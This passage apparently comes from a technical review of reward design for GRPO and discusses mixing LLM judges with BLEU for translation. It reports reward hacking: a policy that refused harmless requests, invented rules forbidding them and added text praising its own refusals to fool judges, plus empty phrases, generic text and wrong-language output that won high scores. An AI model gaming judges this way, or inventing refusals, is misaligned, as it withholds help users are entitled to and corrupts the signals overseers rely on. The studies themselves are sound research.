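Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, used two prompted judges, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-v4-Pro, to compare translation systems on 396 passages with idioms, slang and technical terms. On 91 passages, the judges agreed with each other but disagreed with BLEURT, a neural metric that compares a translation with its reference. In the disagreements that Yang and colleagues inspected, the judges found wrong numerical relations, reversed meanings and invented content. But the judges had a lot of help, since their prompts included the source, a human reference and an expert's comment on the passage.

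With less help, a judge can miss an error of the same kind. In another of their examples, a Chinese notice uses an expression that means customers pay 75% of the price. A judge that scored each translation separately gave full marks to both "All menu items are 25% off today", which is correct, and "All menu items are 75% off today", which is wrong but equally fluent. The error became noticeable when the judge compared the two translations side by side.

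### With or without a reference

A developer who uses BLEU already has references and can add them to the judge's prompt with little extra work, which usually makes the judge more accurate. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports that references from frontier models substantially helped weaker judges, and that human-written references helped strong ones too. Models then judged their own outputs with the references as a guide and trained on the results. On average, they scored 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than models trained with reference-free judging. Both benchmarks use LLM judges, so part of the gain could come from learning to produce outputs that LLM judges in general score highly.

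The reference can also come from another model. In *ExTrans* (2025), a stronger model translates each source text, and an LLM judge compares the policy's translation with the stronger model's.

In a composite reward, the judge may make some of the same mistakes as BLEU, such as marking down correct paraphrases. The judge's prompt should therefore explain that other answers can be as good as the reference.

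### One output at a time or the whole group

A binary verdict suits a requirement that an output either meets or doesn't, such as being in the right language. Quality needs a finer scale, because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose outputs all get the same score. The scores also have to rank the outputs in a group correctly. Yang and colleagues gave different scorers groups of two to four translations, without a reference, and measured how often they ordered pairs within a group correctly. Human ratings supplied the correct order for most of the test sets. On the hard passages, a scorer was correct if it preferred an expert's translation to a machine's.

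| Scorer | Correct pairs, all test sets | Correct pairs, hard passages |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40.0% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one translation at a time | 51.7% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one translation at a time | 56.2% | 51.3% |
| CometKiwi-XXL (translation quality metric) | 60.2% | 46.7% |
| 7B reward model trained on preference pairs | 62.1% | 58.8% |
| 7B judge trained to compare whole groups | 64.4% | 73.9% |
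| DeepSeek-R1, whole group in one prompt | 67.7% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole group in one prompt | 70.1% | 88.9% |

Two large prompted judges did worse than a small trained reward model when they scored translations separately, but better than all the trained scorers when they compared the whole group. Ties explain part of the difference, because the test counts a tie as an error whenever the correct order has a winner. A tie between a good and a bad output also hurts GRPO, because the judge's scores then don't favor the good one.

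### What judging costs

For a prompt with eight outputs, the judge's work varies greatly with the method:

| Method | Calls per prompt |
|---|---|
| Trained reward model | 8, with no text to generate |
| One score per output, without reasoning | 8, with only a score to generate |
| One score per output, after reasoning | 8, with about 7,900 tokens of reasoning in total |
| Comparison of every pair | 28 |
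| Rubric with ten criteria, one call for each | 80 |

The reasoning figure uses 982 tokens per judgment, the average Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured for their most thorough judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used 32 A100 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. Pairwise comparison took about six times as long on the same hardware. Comparing a whole group takes only one call, but the prompt is longer, and Yang and colleagues warn that their trained version may rank less accurately in groups larger than those it was trained on.

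Zhang and colleagues, whose rubric method appeared earlier, use a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge, so they don't need a larger model. They argue that language models are often better at recognizing good answers than at writing them. Such a judge probably makes some of the same mistakes as the policy, which strengthens the case for adding a score like BLEU that compares answers with an outside reference.

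### Reasoning judges in training

A judge that does well on a fixed test set may still be a poor reward, because training can lead the policy to outputs that the test set doesn't contain. Liu and colleagues studied this in a controlled experiment, using gpt-oss-120b as the "gold standard" to score answers to general instructions from 0 to 9, without references. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores. Some learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to reason first, initially by imitating the gold standard's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold standard's.

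Each small judge then supplied the reward for GRPO. The policies were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Liu and colleagues scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts, using both the judge from training and the gold standard.

Nearly all the policies eventually scored close to the maximum from their own judge. With non-reasoning judges, the gold standard's scores rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14B judge did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold standard's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

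Agreement with the gold standard before training would not have predicted this. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement | Policy's score from the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
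| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Collapsed |

The 14B judge agreed with the gold standard more than the 4B reasoning judge did, but training on it produced far worse results. Rubrics raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 but did not stop reward hacking. Judges that wrote about 40 tokens of reasoning per judgment led to worse reward hacking than those that wrote 200, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 did better than both.

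The apparent success of the reasoning judges was reward hacking too. When Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found the same strategy throughout. The policy would refuse a harmless request, invent a rule that forbade it, and add text declaring the refusal correct. The gold-standard judge gave these outputs high scores even though its instructions warned against manipulative text, and adding warnings about this strategy did not help.

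The strategy also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, this 8B policy scored 89.6, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. This result does not show whether the strongest judges of late 2026 would accept the same text.

The most likely explanation is that the small judges learned the gold standard's weaknesses along with its reasoning. A policy that fooled the small judge then also fooled the large one. The experiment gives little reason to trust a reasoning judge on its own and shows that a second LLM judge may not reveal the problem.

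BLEU would probably have given these refusals low scores, because a refusal shares few word sequences with an essay on the requested subject, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. GRPO compares outputs within a group, so BLEU can help only while some outputs still answer the request. Once all eight are refusals, any differences in their BLEU scores are accidental, and the reward no longer favors answering.

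### Padding, style and self-preference

Many judge errors are systematic preferences. *RLearner-LLM* (2026) names verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers, and self-preference bias, a preference for text like the judge's own. To counter them, it adds to the reward a score for whether one text logically follows from another. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how policies trained with a preference for length write increasingly long answers, filled with repetition, elaborate formatting and empty phrases.

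BLEU penalizes most padding, including repetition, unless the output is too short. If an output is half the reference's length, the brevity penalty multiplies its score by 0.37. Padding it to full length with unmatched words removes the penalty and roughly halves the n-gram precisions, so its BLEU score rises by about a third.

Self-preference is harder to correct if the judge model also wrote the references, because BLEU would then reward the same phrases the judge tends to score highly. References from people or an unrelated model should avoid this, though none of these studies tested it.

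Developers can also train the judge to resist such preferences. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) adds misleading surface features to preference pairs and uses GRPO to reward the judge for still choosing the better answer. The training covers only the misleading features that developers include.

### DeepTrans, a translator trained by a judge

Literary translation suits an LLM judge because good translations differ widely in wording. In *Deep Reasoning Translation via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Meng and Zhou (2025) trained DeepTrans, a 7B Qwen model that reasons before translating English literature into Chinese. They rejected BLEU because high-quality literary references are very hard to collect. They first trained the model with brief SFT on 4,000 general translations by DeepSeek-R1, then used GRPO, prompting DeepSeek-v3 to judge the translations without references.

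$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the format is wrong} \\ \text{translation score} + 20 \times \text{thought score} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The translation score runs from 0 to 100 and the thought score from 0 to 2, and the maximum reward is 140. The thought score depends on how thoroughly the policy analysed the source before translating. For the format, a program checks the layout, and the judge checks that the translation contains no added explanation. Scoring takes up to three judge calls per output, or up to 24 for a group of eight. The judge ran on half of the 16 GPUs used for training.

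Wang and colleagues also report what happened when they changed the reward:

- Without the thought score, the policy soon stopped reasoning and wrote only the translation.
- With a minimum length of ten tokens in place of the thought score, it wrote a few empty phrases about understanding the sentence and translating it accurately. Both versions did clearly worse than DeepTrans on every measure and sometimes mixed languages.
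- With an added penalty for reasoning longer than 400 tokens, the policy improved more slowly.

The policy did what each reward required and little more. BLEU might have discouraged the mixed languages, but it would not have detected the empty reasoning, because a developer would compute it only on the translation.

The judge's stylistic bias also affected the translations. By step 300, DeepTrans was writing in a classical literary style that DeepSeek-v3 evidently scored highly but that Wang and colleagues considered unsuitable for general use. Where the source says only that a note "was rather short", one translation added that it nevertheless expressed a thousand feelings. The policy later abandoned the style when trained with a 5-point translation score, but a version trained with a 3-point score moved further into it and wrote something close to ancient poetry. Wang and colleagues suspect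 that a coarse scale hides small improvements, so the policy can't correct a bad habit gradually.

BLEU against references in plain modern Chinese would probably have penalized both the style and the invented feelings. It would also have penalized good literary choices that the reference translator did not make. If a judge's preference for a style is the only problem, describing the wanted style in its prompt is a simpler first remedy.

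### Generic text and the wrong language

The clearest evidence that BLEU can detect another scorer's failure comes from an older experiment with a neural metric, not an LLM judge. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) first trained small translation models in the ordinary way, then used minimum risk training, which generates several candidate translations and shifts probability towards those that score well on a chosen metric.

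With BLEURT as the metric, the English-to-German model began to translate unrelated sources into nearly the same text, which praised a hotel's location and helpful staff. The two most frequent versions of this text made up 1,075 of the model's 3,003 test translations. BLEURT scored such a text 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against a reference sentence about sunshine. During training, the model's BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU fell by 100%.

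Yan and colleagues traced the hotel text to the many hotel reviews in the translation data. The model had learned to write such sentences easily, and BLEURT did not penalize them. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore, the embedding-similarity metric, or COMET prevented the collapse. The test translations became as varied as the human references. Adding ordinary training on the references also helped. Yan and colleagues did not try BLEURT with BLEU, but the BERTScore result supports the general idea of pairing a learned scorer with one that matches words.

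Later results with larger models are more favorable to BLEURT. Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7B Qwen model with several rewards, and had gpt-oss-120b judge the results. The following scores are for translation from English into seven European languages:

| Reward | Judge's score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 65.7 |
| BLEURT | 82.0 |
| CometKiwi | 75.4 |
| 7B reward model trained on preference pairs | 64.9 |
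| 7B judge trained to score one output at a time | 8.2 |
| 7B judge trained to compare the whole group | 83.9 |

BLEURT did not cause a collapse here. A modern language model rarely writes about hotels when asked to translate something else, so training may never have exposed that weakness. The reward model and the one-at-a-time judge also failed, but by rewarding English text when the task called for another language. Both had learned only from Chinese–English examples, but so had the group judge, which avoided the problem. A developer can specify the required language in a judge's prompt, but a trained scorer has to learn it from suitable examples.

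Metrics that don't use a reference have similar gaps. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) found that training on such metrics could lead a model to repeat the source sentence instead of translating it. In one example, the metric xCOMET gave 97.9 out of 100 to a Korean translation when the task called for Chinese. Another metric, MetricX, gave a good score to a Chinese translation with an invented clause. The paper's remedy combines MetricX with a word-alignment score, which falls when the translation omits or adds content, and gives the minimum reward to any output in the wrong language.

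BLEU should catch copied source text and wrong-language output, because neither shares many words with a reference in the right language. It should also penalize an added clause, but only in proportion to its length. None of these experiments used BLEU as the reward. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues could not have, because their method is meant for languages with few reference translations. A language detector can enforce the language requirement without references, and more reliably than BLEU.

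### Which weakness a policy finds first

Judges that see a reference answer can also accept outputs with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the model's outputs collapsed into short phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. The judge, a prompted Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, rewarded these phrases even though it had the correct answer. Smaller judges became more robust when they were retrained with such phrases as negative examples.

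A judge may have many such weaknesses, and most never matter in training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which one a policy would exploit first. Training can reinforce a bad output only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the rate at which the policy writes it by the rate at which the judge accepts it, and called the product exposure. They did 36 GRPO runs on mathematics problems, with seven judges that used a reference answer, and the policy exploited the judge in 12 of them. The first weakness exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

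A more accurate judge can be a worse reward. One judge had an accuracy of 0.979 on ordinary answers and another had 0.933. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one, because the more accurate judge accepted more of the empty outputs that the policies tended to write.

Lyu and colleagues had to use SFT to plant the bad outputs, which were otherwise too rare. Only 19 of 174,760 outputs from the original policy were of the kinds they studied, and policies without planted examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The result therefore shows what determines the first exploit but not how often exploitation occurs in practice. A developer can still apply the method before training by sampling a few thousand outputs, looking for empty or evasive ones, and checking how often the judge accepts each kind.

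Policies exploited the judge only on hard problems. If a policy gets seven of eight answers wrong and the judge accepts an empty eighth, the empty answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would. BLEU would score an empty phrase near zero when the reference is a full text. For a task such as translation, it would also give partial credit to genuine but flawed attempts.

Adding BLEU to the reward may still not change the update. Suppose the judge gives seven honest attempts 0 and an empty output 1, while their BLEU scores are 0.3 and 0. With equal weights, the rewards are 0.15 for each attempt and 0.5 for the empty output. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the empty output's advantage is 2.65, the same as with the judge alone. If the weights add up to 1, BLEU's weight must be above about 0.77 for the honest attempts to rank higher. A rule that rejects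 empty outputs would work without giving BLEU so much influence.

### Errors that copy the reference

As the aspirin example showed, BLEU makes the judge's mistake worse when an output copies the reference except for one decisive word. The same would happen with the menu notice. If the reference is "All menu items are 25% off today", the mistranslation with "75%" has a BLEU of 0.49, counting the percentage as one word. The correct paraphrase "Everything on the menu is 25% off today" has a BLEU of 0.22. If the judge gives both full marks, the composite reward is higher for the mistranslation at any positive BLEU weight.

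None of these studies trained a policy on a judge and BLEU together to see whether such errors increase. The arithmetic suggests they could, especially if the policy learns to reproduce the usual phrasing of its references without checking the details. The judge has to catch these errors. Its prompt can include the reference and ask specifically about negations, names, numbers and units, and a program can compare the numbers directly.

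## Putting the two scores on one scale

A coefficient in a composite reward means little without the units of the score it multiplies. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Literary Translation*, used GRPO to train models that translate English literature into Chinese, with one of the few published rewards that add BLEU to a learned judgment of quality. The judgment came from a trained reward model, because they considered a prompted judge too expensive to run on every output. Their reward is

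$$r = r_{\text{RM}} + 0.05 \cdot \text{BLEU} + r_{\text{format}}$$

The reward model's score is usually between −3 and 3, while BLEU ranges from 0 to 100. The format term is 0 if the output is valid JSON with the translation in the right field, and −5 otherwise. Lin and colleagues chose a coefficient of 0.05 after comparing several.

With BLEU on a 0–100 scale and a coefficient of 0.05, 20 BLEU points add as much to the reward as one point from the reward model, and a perfect BLEU score adds 5. NLTK reports BLEU on a 0–1 scale, where the same coefficient would add at most 0.05, so it would take a coefficient of 5 to give BLEU the same weight.

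The difference between two reward-model scores gives a rough probability that the higher-scoring output is better. Lin and colleagues trained the model with the Bradley–Terry loss, which treats this difference as the log-odds. A difference of 1 therefore means a probability of about 73%, and a difference of 0.3 means about 57%. A prompted judge's scores have no such meaning by default, so the developer has to find out what a one-point difference means.

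### Nominal and effective weight

GRPO compares outputs only within a group, so the spread of each score within the group matters more than its possible range. Suppose the policy writes four translations of a sentence. The reward model gives them 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and their BLEU scores are 14, 30, 22 and 18. These numbers are invented, but they show how the result changes with the coefficient on BLEU (the reward model's coefficient stays at 1):

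| BLEU coefficient | BLEU's effective weight | Advantage, output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1% | +1.33 | +0.46 | −0.45 | −1.35 |
| 0.01 | 15% | +1.13 | +0.71 | −0.42 | −1.43 |
| 0.05 | 47% | +0.23 | +1.39 | −0.23 | −1.39 |
| 1 | 95% | −1.11 | +1.55 | +0.14 | −0.58 |

The first row shows the mistake described above, a coefficient of 0.05 with BLEU on the 0–1 scale. In the last row, the developer simply adds the two scores, and the group's ranking is the same as BLEU's. Mintlify's *grpo trainer*, a copy of the documentation for Hugging Face's training library, lists equal weights as the default for multiple reward functions, so this mistake is easy to make.

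The second column is the effective weight, the share of the differences in reward that comes from BLEU. A simple way to calculate it is to multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of its score within the group:

$$\text{effective weight of BLEU} = \frac{w_B\,\sigma_B}{w_J\,\sigma_J + w_B\,\sigma_B}$$

Here σ_J is 0.335 for the reward model and σ_B is 5.92 for BLEU. The two scores have equal influence when the coefficient on BLEU is 0.335/5.92, or about 0.057. Output 2 overtakes output 1 at a much smaller coefficient, 0.01875, because their reward model scores differ by only 0.3 while their BLEU scores differ by 16 points.

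That early reversal isn't necessarily a mistake, because a difference of 0.3 is only a weak preference for output 1. Lin and colleagues' reward model ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, and 69% of the pairs that the labelling language model rated closest in quality. Another score could reasonably decide some of those close cases.

The theory behind effective weight comes from *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025), which derives how strongly each component of a summed reward correlates with the advantage. If the components are uncorrelated, this correlation is the component's standard deviation multiplied by its coefficient, then divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. In the example, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 lowers the reward model's correlation with the advantage from 0.98 to 0.73 and raises BLEU's from 0.10 to 0.63.

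The scores may also be correlated. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that the variance of the total reward is the sum of the components' variances and their covariances. If the judge scores free paraphrases higher while BLEU scores copies of the reference higher, the covariance is negative and the scores partly cancel. GRPO then divides by a smaller standard deviation, which enlarges the remaining differences.

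Other terms in the reward can shrink the influence of both scores. Suppose 15 outputs in a group of 16, the size Lin and colleagues used, are valid translations whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.43, as in the example with a coefficient of 0.05. If the last output breaks the format and its reward is 5 below their average, the group's standard deviation rises to 1.28. Differences between the valid translations then count a third as much, and even a translation slightly below the average of the valid ones gets a positive advantage.

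### Why a shared range isn't enough

Converting both scores to a range of 0 to 1 removes the mismatch in units. A judge's rating from 1 to 5, for example, becomes (rating − 1)/4. But the two scores can still have very different spreads.

Ichihara and colleagues trained three small models to translate English into Japanese, with a reward that added BLEURT, a neural translation metric, to a readability score. Across a set of test translations, the standard deviation was about 0.05 to 0.09 for BLEURT and 0.13 to 0.23 for readability. These figures are for variation across different sentences, but readability also varied more during training, so equal coefficients gave it most of the influence.

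The Llama model showed the result most clearly. After ordinary GRPO, its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing English. GPT-4o-mini, a prompted judge that was not part of the reward, preferred the trained model's translations to the starting model's in only 35.6% of cases. When Ichihara and colleagues gave the two scores equal spread, it preferred the trained model's in 68.8%.

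Unequal spread was most harmful when one score also had an exploitable flaw. In English-to-Chinese translation, a similar readability score led the Llama model to write something other than Chinese in 68.7% of its outputs. The judge preferred its translations to the starting model's in 33.2% of cases, compared with 71.7% when the scores had equal spread. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for the wrong language, the gap nearly disappeared, and the judge preferred the trained model's translations in 71.5% of cases with ordinary GRPO and 74.0% with equal spread. Among the larger models they tested, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had the original problem slightly, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no clear sign of it.

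The balance between the judge and BLEU can shift from one prompt to the next. Suppose the judge is binary, both scores have a coefficient of 0.5, and BLEU has a standard deviation of 0.06 in every group. If the judge passes four of eight outputs, its standard deviation is 0.5 and BLEU's effective weight is 11%. If it passes seven, BLEU's effective weight is 15%. If it passes all eight, its scores have no spread, so BLEU's effective weight is 100%.

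### When BLEU overturns the judge

For any two outputs, a simple rule gives the weight at which BLEU reverses the judge's preference. Let the weights add up to 1, with w as BLEU's share. The judge prefers one output by a margin ΔJ, and BLEU prefers the other by a margin ΔB. The composite reward favors BLEU's choice when

$$w\,\Delta B > (1-w)\,\Delta J, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad w > \frac{\Delta J}{\Delta J + \Delta B}$$

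If the weights don't add up to 1, the condition is w_B/w_J > ΔJ/ΔB. Ichihara and colleagues derive the same ratio to show that rescaling the components can change which output GRPO favors.

In the aspirin example, smoothed BLEU is higher for output A (which reverses the advice) than for output B (the correct paraphrase), with a difference ΔB of 0.457. If the judge gives A 0.1 and B 0.9, the dangerous output A gets the higher combined reward once BLEU's share passes 0.64. If the judge's scores are closer, at 0.4 and 0.6, that threshold drops to 0.30. Without smoothing, B's BLEU is zero and the two thresholds fall to 0.61 and 0.28.

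BLEU can more easily overturn a judge whose scores stay near the middle of the scale than one that uses the whole scale, even if both rank every pair correctly. Replacing one judge with another can therefore change the result. A developer can test a proposed weight by collecting pairs in which the judge is right and BLEU is wrong, calculating the weight at which BLEU overturns the judge for each pair, and counting how many of these thresholds fall below the proposed weight.

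With a binary judge, a pass and a fail differ by 1, while two BLEU scores on the 0–1 scale differ by at most 1. If the judge has more than half of the total weight, every output that passes therefore ranks above every output that fails, and BLEU only affects the order of outputs with the same verdict.

The same argument works for finer scales. If the judge has k equally spaced ratings converted to the 0–1 range, neighboring ratings differ by 1/(k − 1), and the threshold is at least 1/k. BLEU cannot reverse even a one-step difference if its share is below 0.2 on a five-point scale, or below 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Most groups allow a larger share. If BLEU never differs by more than 0.3 within a group, its share on a five-point scale can be as high as 0.45 without reversing the judge's ranking.

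A correct output can score above every failed one and still get a negative advantage. Suppose the reward weights a binary judge at 0.7 and BLEU at 0.3, and the judge passes seven of eight outputs. One of the seven is a paraphrase with a BLEU of 0.05, and all the other outputs, including the failed one, have a BLEU of 0.45. The paraphrase gets a reward of 0.715, which is above the failed output's 0.135 but below the group's average of 0.7325. Its advantage, after dividing by the group's standard deviation, is −0.08, so training makes a correct answer slightly less likely.

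### When the judge gives every output the same score

If the judge scores all outputs in a group alike, its contribution is a constant, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes BLEU's coefficient as well:

$$A_i = \frac{w_B\,(\text{BLEU}_i - \operatorname{mean}(\text{BLEU}))}{w_B\,\operatorname{std}(\text{BLEU})} = \frac{\text{BLEU}_i - \operatorname{mean}(\text{BLEU})}{\operatorname{std}(\text{BLEU})}$$

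When the judge gives four outputs the same score, and rewards are normalized by the group's mean and standard deviation, BLEU scores of 0.20, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.18 give advantages of −0.45, 1.34, 0.45 and −1.34, whether BLEU's weight is 0.9 or 0.05. Even chance matches with the reference text then push the policy about as hard as a real difference in quality would.

In practice, software adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which slightly limits the effect. With a constant of 0.0001, as in Ichihara and colleagues' code, the largest advantage in this group is still 1.23 at a weight of 0.05. It falls to 0.25 only when the weight is as low as 0.001.

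Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved a closely related lemma in *Correct Is Not Enough*. They trained a model to write plans that a second, frozen model turned into code. The reward combined the result of running the code with a judge's quality score for the plan, multiplied by how much the plan had helped the frozen model. The lemma is that a judge that gives every plan in a group the same score adds nothing to the ranking. They also proved that GRPO cancels any constant added to every reward in a group, so a constant judge also adds nothing when its score is added to BLEU instead of multiplied by another term.

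A prompted Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, used as the judge, gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged samples (95.5%). If its scores were independent, about 69% of groups of eight samples would receive only maximum scores. The policy trained with this judge solved about 51.5% of the coding problems, compared with 54.9% for a policy trained with a specialised reward model and 52.3% for one trained only on whether the code worked.

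Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows most clearly that a small coefficient offers no protection, though on a different kind of task. Wang trained language models to complete household tasks in a text-based game, with a main reward for finishing the task and a small extra reward, calculated by a fixed rule, for predicting the next observation. Whenever every attempt in a group failed, only the small rewards differed much, and the advantages reached similar sizes with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. All three policies learned to stay in predictable situations instead of finishing the task, and ended with success rates of 0% or 1%, compared with 49.5% for a policy without the extra reward.

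The same collapse may not occur in translation, because Wang's experiment used neither a judge nor BLEU, and a policy can't raise BLEU by standing still. The coefficient still cancels in the same way, however. Wang also tried replacing the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance, which is relevant to BLEU because some of its matches occur by chance. The policy did not collapse, but its success rate was only 23.4%.

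A second score can also be useful when the first is tied across a group. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a diversity score to an accuracy score partly because the policy would otherwise learn nothing from a group with equal accuracy scores. Whether BLEU helps as a tiebreaker probably depends on why the judge's scores are equal. If all the outputs are poor, BLEU may favor those closer to a good answer. If all are good, it mostly rewards matching the reference's wording. If the judge has missed an error, as with the menu notice, BLEU may favor the output that contains it.

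### Standardizing each score

One way to make nominal weights match effective weights is to standardize each score within its group before adding them:

$$A_i = w_J\,\frac{J_i - \operatorname{mean}(J)}{\operatorname{std}(J)} + w_B\,\frac{\text{BLEU}_i - \operatorname{mean}(\text{BLEU})}{\operatorname{std}(\text{BLEU})}$$

This is Ichihara and colleagues' method, except that they weighted the scores equally. With it, BLEU gives the same advantages on a 0–1 scale as on a 0–100 scale. In the translation example, a share of 0.2 for BLEU keeps output 1 first, with 0.84 against 0.66 for output 2. Output 2 moves ahead once BLEU's share passes 0.25.

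Standardizing also preserves BLEU's coefficient when the judge's scores are tied, provided that no later step divides by the group's standard deviation again. If BLEU's share is 0.2, the largest advantage in the tied group above falls from 1.34 to 0.27. The judge's share is not passed on to BLEU. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a related method called GDPO, describes this as a drawback, because fixed weights leave a component's share unused when its scores stop varying.

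The method treats small and large differences alike, which is a serious weakness. If a judge gives seven outputs 0.9 and one 0.8, the last gets a standardized score of −2.65, the same as if the others had passed and it had failed. BLEU scores that differ only by chance also get the same spread as scores that differ greatly.

Standardizing can undo the guarantee for binary judges. Suppose the judge passes four of eight outputs, and one of the failed outputs copies the reference except for a decisive word. Its BLEU is 0.5, while the other seven have 0.1. On the original scales with equal weights, the copy has a reward of 0.25 and each output that passed has 0.55. After standardizing, the judge's scores become 1 and −1, and BLEU becomes 2.65 for the copy and −0.38 for the others, so the copy ranks first.

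Fixed constants avoid this problem. Before training, the developer samples groups of outputs from the starting policy, measures the typical spread of each score, and divides each score by that same number throughout the run. Unusually small BLEU differences within a group then stay small relative to the judge's. Ichihara and colleagues tried a version of this with means and standard deviations from older translation data. It also prevented reward hacking but gave slightly worse results than standardizing each group. They warn that the right constants vary between kinds of text, such as news and speech, which could make training unstable.

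The constants should be based on the spread of scores within each prompt's group of outputs, not across the whole dataset. Suppose one prompt's outputs have BLEU scores of 0.10 and 0.12, and another's have 0.50 and 0.52. The standard deviation over all four is 0.20, but within each group it is only 0.01. Using the larger number would make BLEU's influence 20 times smaller than intended. The spread can also change as the policy improves, so constants from the start of training may not be suitable by the end.

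### Dropping the final division

Fixed constants do not solve the problem of tied judge scores if GRPO still divides by the group's standard deviation. The developer can turn this division off, so that the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. BLEU then still breaks the tie, but with much less influence. With BLEU's share at 0.2, the tied group above has advantages between −0.006 and 0.006, while a binary judge with a share of 0.8 contributes ±0.4 in a group where it passes half the outputs.

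In Wang's experiments, this change alone raised the final success rate from near zero to 51.6%, about the same as without the prediction reward. Keeping the division and skipping groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, but success reached only 39.6%, probably in part because training discarded so many samples. For a judge and BLEU, the equivalent would be to skip groups in which the judge's scores are tied.

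Noise is another reason to drop the division. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, the minimum error of the update for that prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of those rewards, other factors being equal. Halving the standard deviation therefore quadruples the minimum error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results with continuous, noisy rewards but made little difference with exact binary rewards in mathematics. Sentence-level BLEU is continuous and noisy, so a reward that includes it is more like the first kind.

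Dropping the division by the group's standard deviation does not correct an imbalance between the scores, because it multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same number and leaves their order and relative sizes unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues proved that each component's correlation with the advantage also stays the same, and their experimental results were consistent with this. In the English-to-Chinese task, the Llama model trained without the division wrote something other than Chinese in 70.7% of its outputs, about as often as the model trained with it.

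Without division by each group's standard deviation, the overall size of the reward also matters. Doubling both weights doubles every advantage, which strengthens the reward relative to any KL penalty and may require a different learning rate. As a compromise, the training library can divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the overall size steadier without enlarging the small differences in a tied group to full size.

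The safest starting point for combining a judge with BLEU is probably to rescale each score with fixed constants and use either batch scaling or no division. The developer can then convert the weights back to the original units and use the crossover rule to check which of the judge's preferences BLEU could reverse. None of these studies tested this exact combination.

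## Setting the weights

The right weight for BLEU depends on how often the judge and BLEU are wrong about the particular policy's outputs, so no formula can give it. Many published weights are educated guesses. *MedUPS* (2026), a study of uncommon medical cases, used a GRPO reward from a prompted judge that scored each answer for correctness, grounding in the case, specificity and completeness. The researchers chose weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1 in advance, tried no others, and say they do not know how much the choice matters.

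A developer can narrow the choice in three steps:

1. Score outputs that people have labeled, and rule out weights that rank them badly.
2. Train short runs from one checkpoint at several of the remaining weights, and also with the judge alone and BLEU alone.
3. Compare every run with the starting checkpoint, using measures that are not part of the reward.

The first step is cheap because it needs no training, but it can only eliminate bad weights.

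### Testing weights on labeled outputs

Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *No One Size Fits All*, used one of the few published rewards that combine a prompted judge with a form of BLEU. They did not train a language model with it. Their system, QueryBandits, is a bandit, a simple learning algorithm that repeatedly chooses among fixed options and learns which ones bring the most reward. For each question, it picks one of five ways to rewrite the question, such as simplifying it or adding detail. GPT-4o then answers the rewritten question, and the reward is

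$$r = 0.6 \cdot \text{judge} + 0.3 \cdot \text{fuzzy match} + 0.1 \cdot \text{BLEU-1}$$

The judge, also based on GPT-4o, compares the answer with a reference and returns 0 or 1. The fuzzy match measures how similar the two texts are as strings, and BLEU-1 counts only single-word matches. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

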